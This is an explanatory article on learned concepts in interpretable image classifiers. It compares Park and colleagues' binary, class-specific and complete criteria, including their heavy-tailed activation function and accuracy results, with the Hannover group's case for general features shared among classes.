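# Binary, class-specific and complete: three criteria for learned concepts in interpretable models

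## Learned concepts and the three criteria

Concept-based models are neural networks, mostly for classifying images, that base each prediction on a layer of concepts a person could in principle inspect. A concept is a property of the input, such as "striped" or "indoors", that the model represents and uses in its prediction. A user who doubts a prediction can look up which concepts the network found in the image and how much each one contributed to the answer. An ordinary network gives the user only a long list of unnamed numbers.

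In the early models, people chose the concepts and marked them by hand in the training images. Such labels are expensive, so some newer models learn their concepts from data, and someone must then work out what the network has learned. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed three requirements for learned concepts in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*. Each concept should be binary, meaning either present or absent. Within any one class of images, it should be almost always on or almost always off. The concepts alone should also be enough for prediction without a large loss of accuracy. Whether these are the right requirements is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on exactly what each one means.

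### Feature extractor and head

An image classifier f takes an image x and returns a class, such as "zebra". It usually has two parts. The feature extractor g turns the image into a list of numbers, the features. The classifier head h turns the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction:

f(x) = h(g(x))

The extractor is a deep network with millions of parameters. The head is usually linear. If c_1, …, c_N are the features, the score of class k is

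s_k = b_k + Σ_j w_jk c_j

where the weight w_jk sets how strongly feature j counts for or against class k, and b_k is a constant. Anyone can follow the head with pencil and paper, while nobody can follow the extractor that way. So if a person knows what c_j stands for, the product w_jk c_j is that property's contribution to the score, and the last step of the prediction becomes readable.

Features must meet two further conditions to count as concepts. The head must receive no information about the image except the features. If other information reaches it through a side channel, the features no longer account for the whole prediction. Each feature must also stand for some property, though the literature is less settled on this condition. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, remarked that a precise definition of a concept is not easy and listed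 desirable properties instead. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a formal definition, which pairs a set of objects with a set of sentences. The sentences hold of every object in the set, and no object outside the set satisfies them all. For example, the sentence "is red" and the set of all red objects form a concept. Adding the sentence "is a zero" narrows the concept to red zeros. Most practical work uses a looser definition, close to the working one given above.

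### Concepts with and without labels

The standard model with labeled concepts is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which first predicts the concepts and then predicts the class from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave it its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They train on images labeled with both concepts and a class. They take an existing network, resize one layer to have one unit per concept, and penalize each unit for departing from its concept label. The concept predictor and the class predictor can be trained separately, one after the other, or jointly. In joint training, a single parameter sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors.

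The design allows an intervention, in which a user replaces a predicted concept value by hand and the head recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues applied it to grading knee x-rays for arthritis, among other tasks. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact can remove it from the predicted concepts and read the new grade. In 2020 the loss of accuracy looked modest. On a task with 200 bird species, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images and a standard network 17.5%, though the versions that trained the two parts separately or in sequence misclassified about 24%.

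*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, distinguishes two orders in which a model can acquire its concepts. In the top-down order, experts or a language model name the concepts first, and the network then learns to detect them. In the bottom-up order, the network first finds recurring patterns in the data, and people or language models name them later. Park and colleagues work bottom-up. They use the term "implicit concepts" for concepts that such a network learns from the data without concept labels and that are interpreted only afterwards.

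Models also differ in the values they pass to the head. A hard concept is passed as 0 or 1, while a soft concept is passed as a graded value, such as a probability of 0.8 that a bed is in the picture, or a logit, the unbounded score from which a network computes such a probability. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which soft values keep more detail but are more prone to leakage. Leakage means that a concept's representation carries more information than the concept's true value does. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Havasi and colleagues introduced hard CBMs in 2022, with a head that sees only rounded concept predictions. Most of the works that Knab and colleagues surveyed still use graded values.

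The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 small color images in ten classes such as "deer", "ship" and "truck". CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses such as "fish" and "trees". CUB, a Caltech dataset and the usual test for concept-based models, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph.

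### The criteria in words and in symbols

Park and colleagues state each of their three criteria in one sentence and present their own network, the implicit concept bottleneck model, designed to meet them. The symbols below make these statements more exact and somewhat stricter.

Binarity means that a concept records presence or absence and nothing in between:

c_j(x) ∈ {0, 1} for every concept j and every image x

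Class specificity concerns all the images of one class together. Across them, each concept should "tend to be consistently activated or deactivated". In symbols:

P(c_j = 1 | class k) is near 0 or near 1, for every concept j and every class k

Anyone with class labels can estimate this probability by counting. Park and colleagues did so for the deer in CIFAR-10, computing the share of deer images that activated each concept. The shares clustered near 0 and near 1, in roughly equal numbers. For comparison, they converted an ordinary network's features to zeros and ones after training, choosing each threshold so that the overall proportion of ones matched. The shares in that network did not cluster this way.

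Completeness compares two accuracies:

accuracy of h on c_1, …, c_N alone ≈ accuracy of a reference model

Park and colleagues use the same network with an ordinary last layer in its extractor as the reference model. With ResNet, a common architecture, the binary version classified 74.8% of the CUB test images correctly and the ordinary version 74.5%. Knab and colleagues define completeness without a reference model. They consider a set of concepts complete if it captures all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. This definition is more demanding because a reference model may itself miss some of that information.

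Only binarity is a yes-or-no criterion. Park and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "consistently" or for the "significant loss in accuracy" that completeness rules out, so anyone who applies the criteria has to choose the thresholds.

### A small example

Suppose a network sorts photographs into four animal classes using three hard concepts. The table shows the share of each class's photographs in which each concept is on. The numbers are invented for a set with equally many photographs of each animal, in which half of the lions are males with manes.

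| Class | Striped | Has a trunk | Maned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Elephant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three concepts are binary, because each is either 0 or 1 in any single photograph. The 0.5 for "maned" is an average over photographs of lions. "Maned" is not class-specific, because knowing that an animal is a lion doesn't determine whether it has a mane. "Striped" and "has a trunk" are class-specific, because every entry in their columns is 0 or 1.

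Class specificity requires a concept to behave consistently within each class. It does not require the concept to be on for only one class, even though the name might suggest it. "Has a trunk" is on for one class and "striped" is on for two, and both meet the criterion. Because "has a trunk" is on for a single class, it is a class detector and only restates the label. Even a column of zeros would pass, although a concept that is never on is useless. Four class detectors, one per animal, would meet all three criteria but add no information to the predicted label.

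CUB provides a real example of concepts that are perfectly consistent within classes but shared among them. The original attribute labels are noisy because a single crowdworker annotated each photograph. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, all crows get black wings. They then kept only the 112 of 312 attributes that were on for at least 10 species. In the resulting labels, the share of a species' photographs with a given attribute is always exactly 0 or 1, and no attribute is a class detector.

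Some of that consistency is an artifact of the vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original annotations and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to annotations that the crowdworkers had marked as certain raised the figure only to about 84%. Part of the mismatch comes from annotators' mistakes, and the rest comes from real differences among photographs of one species, such as when males and females differ in plumage or a branch hides the legs. The visible properties of birds are therefore less class-specific than the labels most CBMs are trained on.

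Completeness holds in the animal example, even though one concept fails class specificity. A linear head with the following scores classifies every photograph correctly (a concept's name stands for its value, 0 or 1):

- zebra: 3 × striped + 2 × maned − 2
- tiger: 2 × striped
- lion: 1
- elephant: 2 × trunk

A zebra with stripes and a mane scores 3 as a zebra, 2 as a tiger and 1 as a lion. A lion gets the right label with or without a mane. Without the third concept, zebras and tigers would give the head identical inputs, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. If tall grass hides a zebra's mane and the extractor outputs 0 for "maned", tiger has the highest score, by 2 to 1. A user can intervene by setting the value to 1, which restores the label "zebra".

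### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory allow a finer statement of class specificity and completeness, and researchers use them to measure learned concepts. Entropy measures how uncertain a value is before anyone looks at it. For a binary concept C that is on with probability p, it is

H(C) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. Among lions, "maned" is on half the time, and its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a binary value. If 98% of lions had manes, it would be 0.14 bits. Class specificity therefore asks that a concept's entropy be close to zero once the class is known. Averaging over the classes gives the conditional entropy H(C | Y), where Y is the class label.

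Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a concept and the label it is the drop in uncertainty about the concept that comes from learning the label:

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the drop in uncertainty about the label from learning the concept. The concept "maned" is on in 37.5% of photographs across all four classes, so its entropy is 0.95 bits. Once the class is known, only lions leave any uncertainty about the concept. They leave 1 bit and make up a quarter of the photographs, so the average is 0.25 bits. The mutual information is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 bits.

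Four equally common classes have an entropy of 2 bits, and the three concepts together provide all of it. "Striped" and "has a trunk" together provide 1.5 bits. Knab and colleagues call a set of concepts complete if its mutual information with the label equals that of the input. Completeness does not guarantee accuracy, because mutual information measures what the best possible head could extract, and a linear head may extract less.

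*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the same notation to define leakage formally. A concept leaks information about the task if the model's representation of it has more mutual information with the label than the concept's true value has.

### Other lists of criteria

Before Park and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) proposed three criteria for concepts used to explain networks that had already been trained. Meaningfulness requires that examples of a concept make sense on their own and that different people associate similar meanings with them. Coherency requires that the examples look alike and differ from examples of other concepts. Importance requires that the concept's presence be necessary for the network to recognize members of a given class. Importance differs from completeness because it concerns whether a single concept is necessary rather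 than whether a whole set of concepts is sufficient.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the first two properties on people. Their method cut images into segments and grouped similar segments into concepts. About 30 participants then looked for the odd one out among six images. They found it 99% of the time with the discovered concepts and 97% with hand-labeled concepts. Participants agreed much less on names. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it, so people may see that some images belong together without agreeing on why.

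*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent list of criteria for models that, like Park and colleagues', learn their concepts during training. The criteria are representativity (the concepts capture the key features of the input), completeness (they support strong performance on the task) and alignment (they correspond to constructs that humans understand). The training objective has a term for each. The first rewards the model for reconstructing the image from the concepts, and the second for predicting the label from them. The third keeps the concepts close to a prior distribution under which each is randomly 0 or 1, and is 1 for only a small share of images. To check the results, De Santis and colleagues estimated the concepts' mutual information with the image and with the label, and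 ran a user study with 72 participants.

De Santis and colleagues also use binary concepts, but as a means to an end. They regard a concept as an atomic unit of knowledge and expected the binary form to help people understand and change it. They also found that zeros and ones could not carry everything the model needs, so they attached a vector of further numbers to each concept, and the head computes its weights from these vectors. Their notion of completeness is therefore looser than that of Park and colleagues, who want the prediction to come from the concepts alone.

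The largest difference is that Park and colleagues do not require a concept to match a human idea, so their list has no counterpart to meaningfulness or alignment. A program can check all three of their criteria from the network's outputs and the class labels, without consulting anyone. In the animal example, a concept that is on for zebras and elephants and off for tigers and lions would pass as class-specific. It might track plant-eating, the typical background in photographs of these animals, or a mixture of textures that has no name. Park and colleagues deal with meaning in a separate step after training, by giving a language model the names of the classes that switch a concept on and the names of those that do not, and asking what distinguishes the two groups.

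## The case for binary, class-specific and complete concepts

Earlier models relied on either human concept labels, which are expensive, or machine-made ones, which can be wrong. To avoid the need for such labels, Park and colleagues argue that a network should first find whatever properties help it classify, and that a language model should interpret those properties afterwards.

### Why learn concepts before naming them

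The cost of human labels grows with the number of images multiplied by the number of concepts. For CUB, crowdworkers who were not bird experts made about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgments. Medical images need specialists to label them. In the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two radiologists graded the arthritis in each image, and a third settled some of their disagreements. Most individual signs, such as bone spurs, had a single reader, who assessed only patients with arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues then dropped 8 of the 18 signs as too rare for a network to learn. A standard CBM cannot learn from the many datasets that have no concept labels, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

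In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotators with two AI models. They asked GPT-3, a language model, to list the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They filtered out near-duplicates and concepts that restated a class name. Then they used CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, to rate every concept on every training image. Finally, they trained each unit of the concept layer to follow CLIP's ratings for one concept.

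The quality of such labels depends heavily on the images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine-made labels with the datasets' own annotations. They measured precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true labels the machine finds). On CUB, the best model, an object detector guided by text, reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On photographs of celebrities, the best model reached 69% and 67%. On computer-generated scenes of simple colored shapes, CLIP reached only 32% and 30%, perhaps because such scenes look unlike its training images.

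A model can predict the class accurately even when its concept labels are bad. On the scenes of colored shapes, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 out of 1 for predicting the class, close to the 0.99 of a CBM trained on the true concept labels. For predicting the concepts, the label-free model scored only 0.31, while the other model scored 0.99. The label-free model's explanations would have misled a user who trusted them.

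These results support the claim that machine-made labels can be unreliable, but not that they always are. Debole and colleagues left out larger annotating models because of their cost, and thought those models might do better. Park and colleagues' plan would keep two advantages even if machine labels improved. First, the classification task determines the concepts, whereas a list written in advance may omit something the task requires. Second, interpretation requires one description per concept instead of one label for every image-concept pair. A wrong description can mislead a reader but does not change the prediction, whereas wrong training labels distort the concept itself.

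The plan still relies on a machine for the descriptions, so it moves the risk of error to a later stage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also names concepts after learning them, but it treats each name as only a hypothesis about what the learned feature tracks. An annotating model then marks whether the named concept is present in a sample of images, including up to 500 that activated the feature, and a CBM learns from these marks. This gives each name a testable meaning, but it brings back some of the image labeling that Park and colleagues avoid.

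### What each criterion contributes

A binary feature divides the images into two groups, so the interpreter only has to find what distinguishes them. If a feature takes graded values, someone must first decide how high a value counts as "present", and the interpretation may change with that decision.

A class-specific concept divides classes, not just images, into two groups. The language model can then compare lists of class names, at most 200 for CUB, instead of thousands of photographs. A few images of a class may still differ from the rest, so Park and colleagues use only images for which the network's output during training is close to 0 or 1.

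Completeness makes the interpretation worth having. If using the concepts greatly reduced accuracy, users would keep the ordinary network or add a side channel, and the concepts would then no longer account for the predictions.

Park and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a bird, Bewick's wren. They picked the five concepts to which the head gives the largest absolute weights for this species. These concepts have the values 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1 in correctly classified photographs, but 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0 in one misclassified photograph. The last four differ, so a user can see where the prediction went wrong and try correcting those values by hand.

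Park and colleagues turn an existing classifier into an implicit concept bottleneck model with one change. They replace the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output, in the last layer of the feature extractor and leave the linear head as it was. The new function enforces binarity, and training for accuracy encourages completeness. The training objective has no term for class specificity, so it has to emerge by itself, as it did for the deer in CIFAR-10.

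Wu, Lin and Tang had observed the same tendency in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015), which gave some reason to expect that it would emerge. In their networks with binary units, some classes consistently turned a given unit on and others consistently turned it off. A few units separated animals from artificial objects. Others responded to simpler visual patterns, such as repetition, square shapes or rough textures.

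### The zero-gradient problem

A binary concept requires a step function, also called the Heaviside function, which outputs 1 if its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Networks with this function are hard to train. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction by multiplying derivatives layer by layer, backward through the network.

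Suppose a concept unit receives an input of −0.3 for a photograph of a zebra and outputs 0, although an output of 1 would improve the prediction. Raising the input to −0.29 leaves the output at 0 and the error unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and the extractor learns nothing from the mistake. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) pointed out in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that the derivative of a binary unit is zero almost everywhere and infinite at the threshold, so gradients can never flow through it.

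Training an ordinary network and rounding its features afterwards avoids the problem, but may destroy much of what the network has learned. When Wu and colleagues did this to the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 38.0%. Retraining the head on the rounded features raised it to only 62.4%. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make features binary during training.

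The straight-through estimator, named by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the step function when the network computes its prediction but replaces the function's derivative during backpropagation. In its simplest form, it passes the gradient through the unit unchanged, as if the output equaled the input. The zebra unit at −0.3 would then receive a signal to increase its input. The estimated gradient is biased, meaning it differs systematically from the true one, but Bengio and colleagues noted that it has the right sign for a single layer.

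Researchers use the name for more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the crude version, with a constant derivative, from one derived for units that switch on with a certain probability. The second version amounts to using the derivative of a smooth curve. Park and colleagues use the name for methods that substitute a smooth function, such as the derivative of an S-shaped curve. Either way, the network computes its prediction with one function and its gradient with another. Park and colleagues blame this mismatch for unstable training and lower accuracy.

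Theory has so far justified the method only for small networks, not for the deep networks that people use for images. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) proves that it finds the best weights for a two-layer binarized network if the inputs follow a normal distribution and there are enough samples. In experiments, the guarantee failed for some other input distributions, and training with noisy labels repeatedly reached the best weights and then left them. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network with binary activations. In one regime, the method is ordinary gradient descent on a simpler, convex problem. Its expected loss then approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n for n training examples, if training runs for n² steps.

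The other older remedy is a steep sigmoid. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and σ(βx) comes closer to a step as the scale β grows. The network uses the same function in the forward and backward passes, so the gradient is exact. However, a steeper curve is flatter away from zero. Its slope is β/4 at zero and falls off roughly as β · exp(−β|x|). With β = 22, the slope is 5.5 at zero but only about six billionths at x = 1, so a unit that far from the threshold can hardly learn.

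Cao, Long and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *HashNet*, which learns binary codes for searching image collections, by making the curve steeper in stages. They first trained the network with a gentle curve, then repeatedly increased the scale and continued training from the existing weights until they could use an exact two-valued function. About ten stages were enough.

Wu and colleagues earlier used a straight ramp, clipped at 0 and 1, whose slope the network learned. An extra term in the objective rewarded steeper slopes, and after training they replaced the ramp with a step. With a binary last layer, their CIFAR-10 network reached 75.8%, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary version. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the binary version reached 56.1% and the ordinary one 56.7%. So in 2015 the last layer could already be made binary with almost no loss of accuracy,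 though the networks were much weaker. Park and colleagues tested the steep sigmoid only at fixed scales, so we can't tell from their results whether their function would beat a gradual schedule like these.

### The heavy-tailed activation function

Park and colleagues' alternative puts one S-shaped curve inside another:

HTAF(x) = σ(a1 · tanh(a0 · x))

The inner function, the hyperbolic tangent, turns any input into a number between −1 and 1. Multiplying by a1 widens that range to between −a1 and a1, and the sigmoid turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid's input never exceeds a1, so its output never exceeds σ(a1). With a1 = 11 this ceiling is 0.99998, which is practically 1. With a1 = 2 it would be 0.88.

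To choose the two parameters, one first sets a tolerance ε. Park and colleagues require the output to be within ε of the step function for every input at least ε away from zero. This holds if a1 is greater than L = ln((1 − ε)/ε) and

a0 ≥ (1/(2ε)) · ln((a1 + L)/(a1 − L))

For ε = 0.1, L is ln 9, or about 2.2. When a1 is large, the logarithm on the right is close to 2L/a1, so the condition becomes a0 · a1 ≥ L/ε = 10 ln 9 ≈ 22. A plain sigmoid needs the same scale, 22, for this tolerance. The new function is therefore no closer to a step near the threshold, and its advantage must come from the tails.

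The chain rule gives the slope, where p stands for the output HTAF(x):

slope = a0 · a1 · (1 − tanh²(a0 · x)) · p(1 − p)

At the threshold, x = 0, the hyperbolic tangent is 0 and p is 1/2, so the slope is a0 · a1/4. Far from zero, p approaches its maximum or minimum, so p(1 − p) is nearly constant, and the factor 1 − tanh²(a0 · x) approaches 4 · exp(−2 · a0 · |x|). The slope therefore decays as exp(−2 · a0 · |x|), at a rate set by a0 alone.

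With a0 = 2 and a1 = 11, one of the pairs that Park and colleagues tried, the function has a slope of 5.5 at zero, the same as a sigmoid of scale 22. In the tails, it decays at a rate of 4, while the sigmoid decays at a rate of 22.

| Input x | Slope of HTAF (a0 = 2, a1 = 11) | Slope of sigmoid (scale 22) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0021 | 0.00037 |
| 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
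| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

At x = 1, the heavy-tailed function's gradient is about 6,000 times the sigmoid's. It is still more than 100,000 times smaller than at zero, so a unit far from the threshold can learn, but only slowly. Both functions decay exponentially, so the tails are heavy only relative to the sigmoid's.

Making a0 as small as possible and a1 correspondingly large fails, although the formula for the decay rate might suggest it. For small arguments, tanh(a0 · x) is nearly equal to a0 · x, so the function turns back into the sigmoid σ(a0 · a1 · x). With a0 = 0.1 and a1 = 220, the slope at x = 1 is 6.5 × 10⁻⁹, almost the same as the sigmoid's. A very large a0 also fails, because the tails decay quickly and the ceiling drops.

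Park and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They trained a network with three hidden layers on a small tabular dataset on abalone, a kind of shellfish. The gradients vanished with the steep sigmoid and with the pairs (8, 2.75) and (11, 2), but not with (2, 11). On another dataset, moderate changes to the pair improved predictions, while extreme values made training unstable. For the image models, they chose among six pairs with a product of about 22, from (0.1, 220) to (5, 4.4).

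### Replacing the curve with a step

Even after training, the heavy-tailed function outputs values such as 0.9998, and may output 0.6 for an input near zero. To get exactly binary concepts, Park and colleagues keep all the trained weights but replace this function, the last operation of the extractor, with a step that outputs 1 if its input is zero or more and 0 otherwise.

Making the outputs binary changes little if few inputs lie near the threshold. In WideResNet, a common image network, about 98% of the outputs were already within 0.01 of 0 or 1. Making them binary left accuracy unchanged at 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 79.5% on CIFAR-100.

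Park and colleagues also prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, the average change in the output is at most proportional to the tolerance, the number of units and the largest weight if inputs seldom fall close to zero. For a layer with hundreds of units, this bound allows a large change, so the measured accuracies are stronger evidence.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

Park and colleagues compared binary and ordinary versions of ResNet, WideResNet and ViT, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs. Each accuracy figure is an average over five runs, and the binary version is listed first.

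| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 94.6% / 94.6% | 80.8% / 80.0% | 74.8% / 74.5% | 72.2% / 72.1% |
| WideResNet | 96.1% / 95.7% | 79.5% / 78.2% | 77.3% / 77.5% | 85.4% / 85.7% |
| ViT | 96.6% / 96.7% | 89.0% / 88.6% | 88.5% / 87.1% | 86.6% / 86.7% |

The binary version did better in seven of the twelve comparisons, equally well in one and worse in four. Its largest gain was 1.4 percentage points, for ViT on CUB, and its largest loss was 0.3 points. The concepts are therefore complete in all twelve cases by Park and colleagues' definition.

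It is less certain that binary concepts improve accuracy. Park and colleagues give no error bars for the image results, reasoning that the split between training and test images is fixed. But even with a fixed split, accuracy varies with the random choices made during training. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on CUB, two standard deviations across runs of an ordinary network came to 0.8 points. If Park and colleagues' networks varied as much, chance alone could produce a half-point difference between two five-run averages.

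Only three of the twelve differences are larger than that, and all three favor the binary version. The binary version may overfit less, since Wu and colleagues found that bounding activations between 0 and 1 narrowed the gap between training and test error. The evidence that the binary version causes no large loss is much stronger than the evidence that it brings a gain.

### Accuracy compared with other concept bottleneck models

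Park and colleagues report a much larger advantage over models with named concepts. On CUB, their WideResNet model reached 77.3%, compared with 72.5% for their own implementation of a standard CBM and 55.7% for a label-free CBM. It also outperformed the label-free model on CIFAR-10 (96.1% vs. 86.5%) and CIFAR-100 (79.5% vs. 65.1%).

The older models have better results on CUB in their original publications. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 74.3% accuracy for their label-free model, almost 19 points more than Park and colleagues obtained with it. Koh and colleagues' joint model reached 80.1%, compared with 77.3% for the implicit model. These results come from different underlying networks, so it is fairer to compare how much accuracy each model lost relative to its own ordinary version.

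| Model on CUB | Ordinary network | With concept layer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, joint training (Koh and colleagues) | 82.5% | 80.1% | −2.4 |
| Label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 76.7% | 74.3% | −2.4 |
| Implicit CBM, WideResNet (Park and colleagues) | 77.5% | 77.3% | −0.2 |

Measured this way, the implicit model still has an advantage, but of about 2 points instead of 5 or 22.

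The gaps on the CIFAR datasets probably have a similar explanation. Park and colleagues say that all the models are built on WideResNet, but their label-free results are almost identical to those that Oikarinen and colleagues published for a weaker network, CLIP's image encoder. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version of the CLIP encoder reached 88.8%, while an ordinary WideResNet reached 95.7%. If the label-free model did use the CLIP encoder, the choice of network accounts for about 7 of the 10 points between the two models on CIFAR-10.

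The models also had different restrictions. Oikarinen and colleagues allowed only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, to keep each explanation short, and their CUB model had 211 concepts. Koh and colleagues' model had 112. The implicit model has no limit on its weights and uses every unit of the layer as a concept, whether or not it matches a human idea. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this freedom rather than from the three criteria.

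### Depth and the number of concepts

The heavy-tailed function reduces vanishing gradients but does not eliminate them. Park and colleagues tested seven networks on the abalone data, using the function in every hidden layer. They counted a gradient as vanished if its size in the first layer fell below 0.00001. With the steep sigmoid, this happened in all seven networks. With the heavy-tailed function, it happened only in the network with five hidden layers, where reducing a0 did not fully solve the problem.

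The implicit model is less exposed to this weakness because it uses the function in only one layer, so the error passes through it just once. Depth matters more for networks with binary units throughout, but the function often does well there too. In a version of WideResNet with step functions in every layer, it gave 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.3% for the straight-through estimator and 74.5% for the steep sigmoid. In spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells, the straight-through estimator did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 91.2% compared with 91.0% for the function.

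A more practical difficulty is the number of concepts, which is set by the width of the extractor's last layer, and designers chose that width for accuracy. ResNet-18 has 512 units there and ViT-Base has 768, far more than a person can check for each prediction. The weights don't clearly single out a few concepts either. For Bewick's wren, the five largest weights in the head range only from 0.107 to 0.084, which suggests that many others are nearly as large. Park and colleagues leave a principled way of choosing the number to future work.

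*AnyBottle* (2026) offers one possible approach. It starts with a fixed network and a large pool of concepts learned without labels, and trains an ordinary classifier on the same network to serve as a teacher. It then builds a short list of concepts, each time adding the one that best explains the remaining errors where the teacher and the concept model disagree. During training it randomly shortens the list so that the first few concepts can give a usable prediction. Easy images then need only a few concepts, while harder ones use more. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the method needed fewer concepts than other models without concept labels and stayed close to the teacher's accuracy. The binary units of an implicit model could in principle serve as the pool.

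## The case for general features shared among classes

Thomas Norrenbrock, Bodo Rosenhahn and others at Leibniz University Hannover also want explanations that are short enough for a person to check. Since 2022 they have built image classifiers that describe each class with about five features and share each feature among many classes. The criteria of Park and colleagues allow class detectors, but the Hannover group rejects them and makes a different part of the model binary.

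### Why a class detector explains little

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) takes its standards from research on how people explain things to one another. An explanation should be compact, with no more than about five features per class, because people can hold about seven items in mind at once. It should also be contrastive, showing why the answer is one class and not a similar one. Its features should be diverse, so that they respond to different parts of the image, and general, so that each captures something several classes have in common.

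Class detectors lack this generality. If a network labels a photograph "Bronzed Cowbird" because its Bronzed Cowbird feature is active, the user doesn't learn which of the bird's properties mattered. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that describing a class with such features has no interpretable meaning, since the class merely represents itself.

The objection is weaker for properties that belong to only one class. In the example with four animals, "has a trunk" is a class detector only because the set contains no mammoths. A user who sees that the feature responds to the trunk still learns which part of the animal the network used. The objection applies fully to a feature that responds to the whole animal, or to anything typical of its class.

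### How sparse models end up with class detectors

A model is sparse if each class depends on only a few features. This makes explanations short, but Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that sparsity alone produces class detectors. Their main example is the network in *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), which assigns each patch of an image to one of many learned "prototypes", such as a certain kind of wing. Each prototype gets a presence score between 0 and 1, and the head adds up these scores using non-negative weights. Training drives most of the weights to zero.

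Nauta and colleagues designed PIP-Net's prototypes so that classes could share them. But when Norrenbrock's group trained PIP-Net on CUB, which has 200 species, the model used 731 prototypes and about 12 per species, so the average prototype was used for only about three species. With so many features available, classes don't have to share them, and the easiest way to keep a class's description short is to use a feature that recognizes only that class. Some of PIP-Net's features had 99% of their activation on a single class.

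Ordinary networks can show the same effect. The PyTorch library offers two versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) fitted a sparse head to each. The head reached 58% accuracy with 4.7 features per class on the older version, and 66% with only 1.1 on the newer one, so most classes in the newer model had their own detector. Someone who judged the two models by sparsity and accuracy alone would prefer the one with class detectors.

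The group's remedy is to allow fewer features than classes. If 200 species share 50 features and each species has five, there are 1,000 links between species and features, so the average feature applies to 20 species. Each species can still have a different description, because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five features from 50.

Park and colleagues' networks have more concepts than classes, so by this argument their concepts could all become class detectors. On CIFAR-10, at least, this did not happen. Deer switched on about half of the concepts, but would have switched on only about a tenth if each concept had detected one of the ten classes.

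### Equal weights

Sharing a feature among classes may not be enough to keep it general. If the weights can take any value, a feature can be shared by 20 classes but have a much larger weight for one of them, and training may then turn it into a detector for that class. The group's first model of this kind, the SLDD-Model of 2022, had this weakness. In its successor, Q-SENN, a feature can only count for a class, count against it or not count at all, always with the same strength. Higher activation therefore raises the scores of all the classes the feature supports by the same amount.

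Norrenbrock and colleagues tested the effect of requiring equal weights by removing the requirement. On CUB, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the evidence for the average prediction with equal weights and 47% without them. Equal weights also made the features more nearly binary. The activations of 80% of the features fell into exactly two clusters with equal weights, compared with 53% without them.

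However, the features did not come closer to human concepts. For each feature, the group found the CUB attribute that raised its activation most and divided the increase by the feature's average activation. This score was 2.2 with equal weights and 3.1 without them. The difference may be partly due to the measure, which favors narrow features. A feature that is active in few images has a low average activation, which makes a high score easier to reach.

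### How QPM selects and assigns features

The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) drops the negative links, so a feature either belongs to a class or does not. It also selects the features and the links together, while Q-SENN selects the features first.

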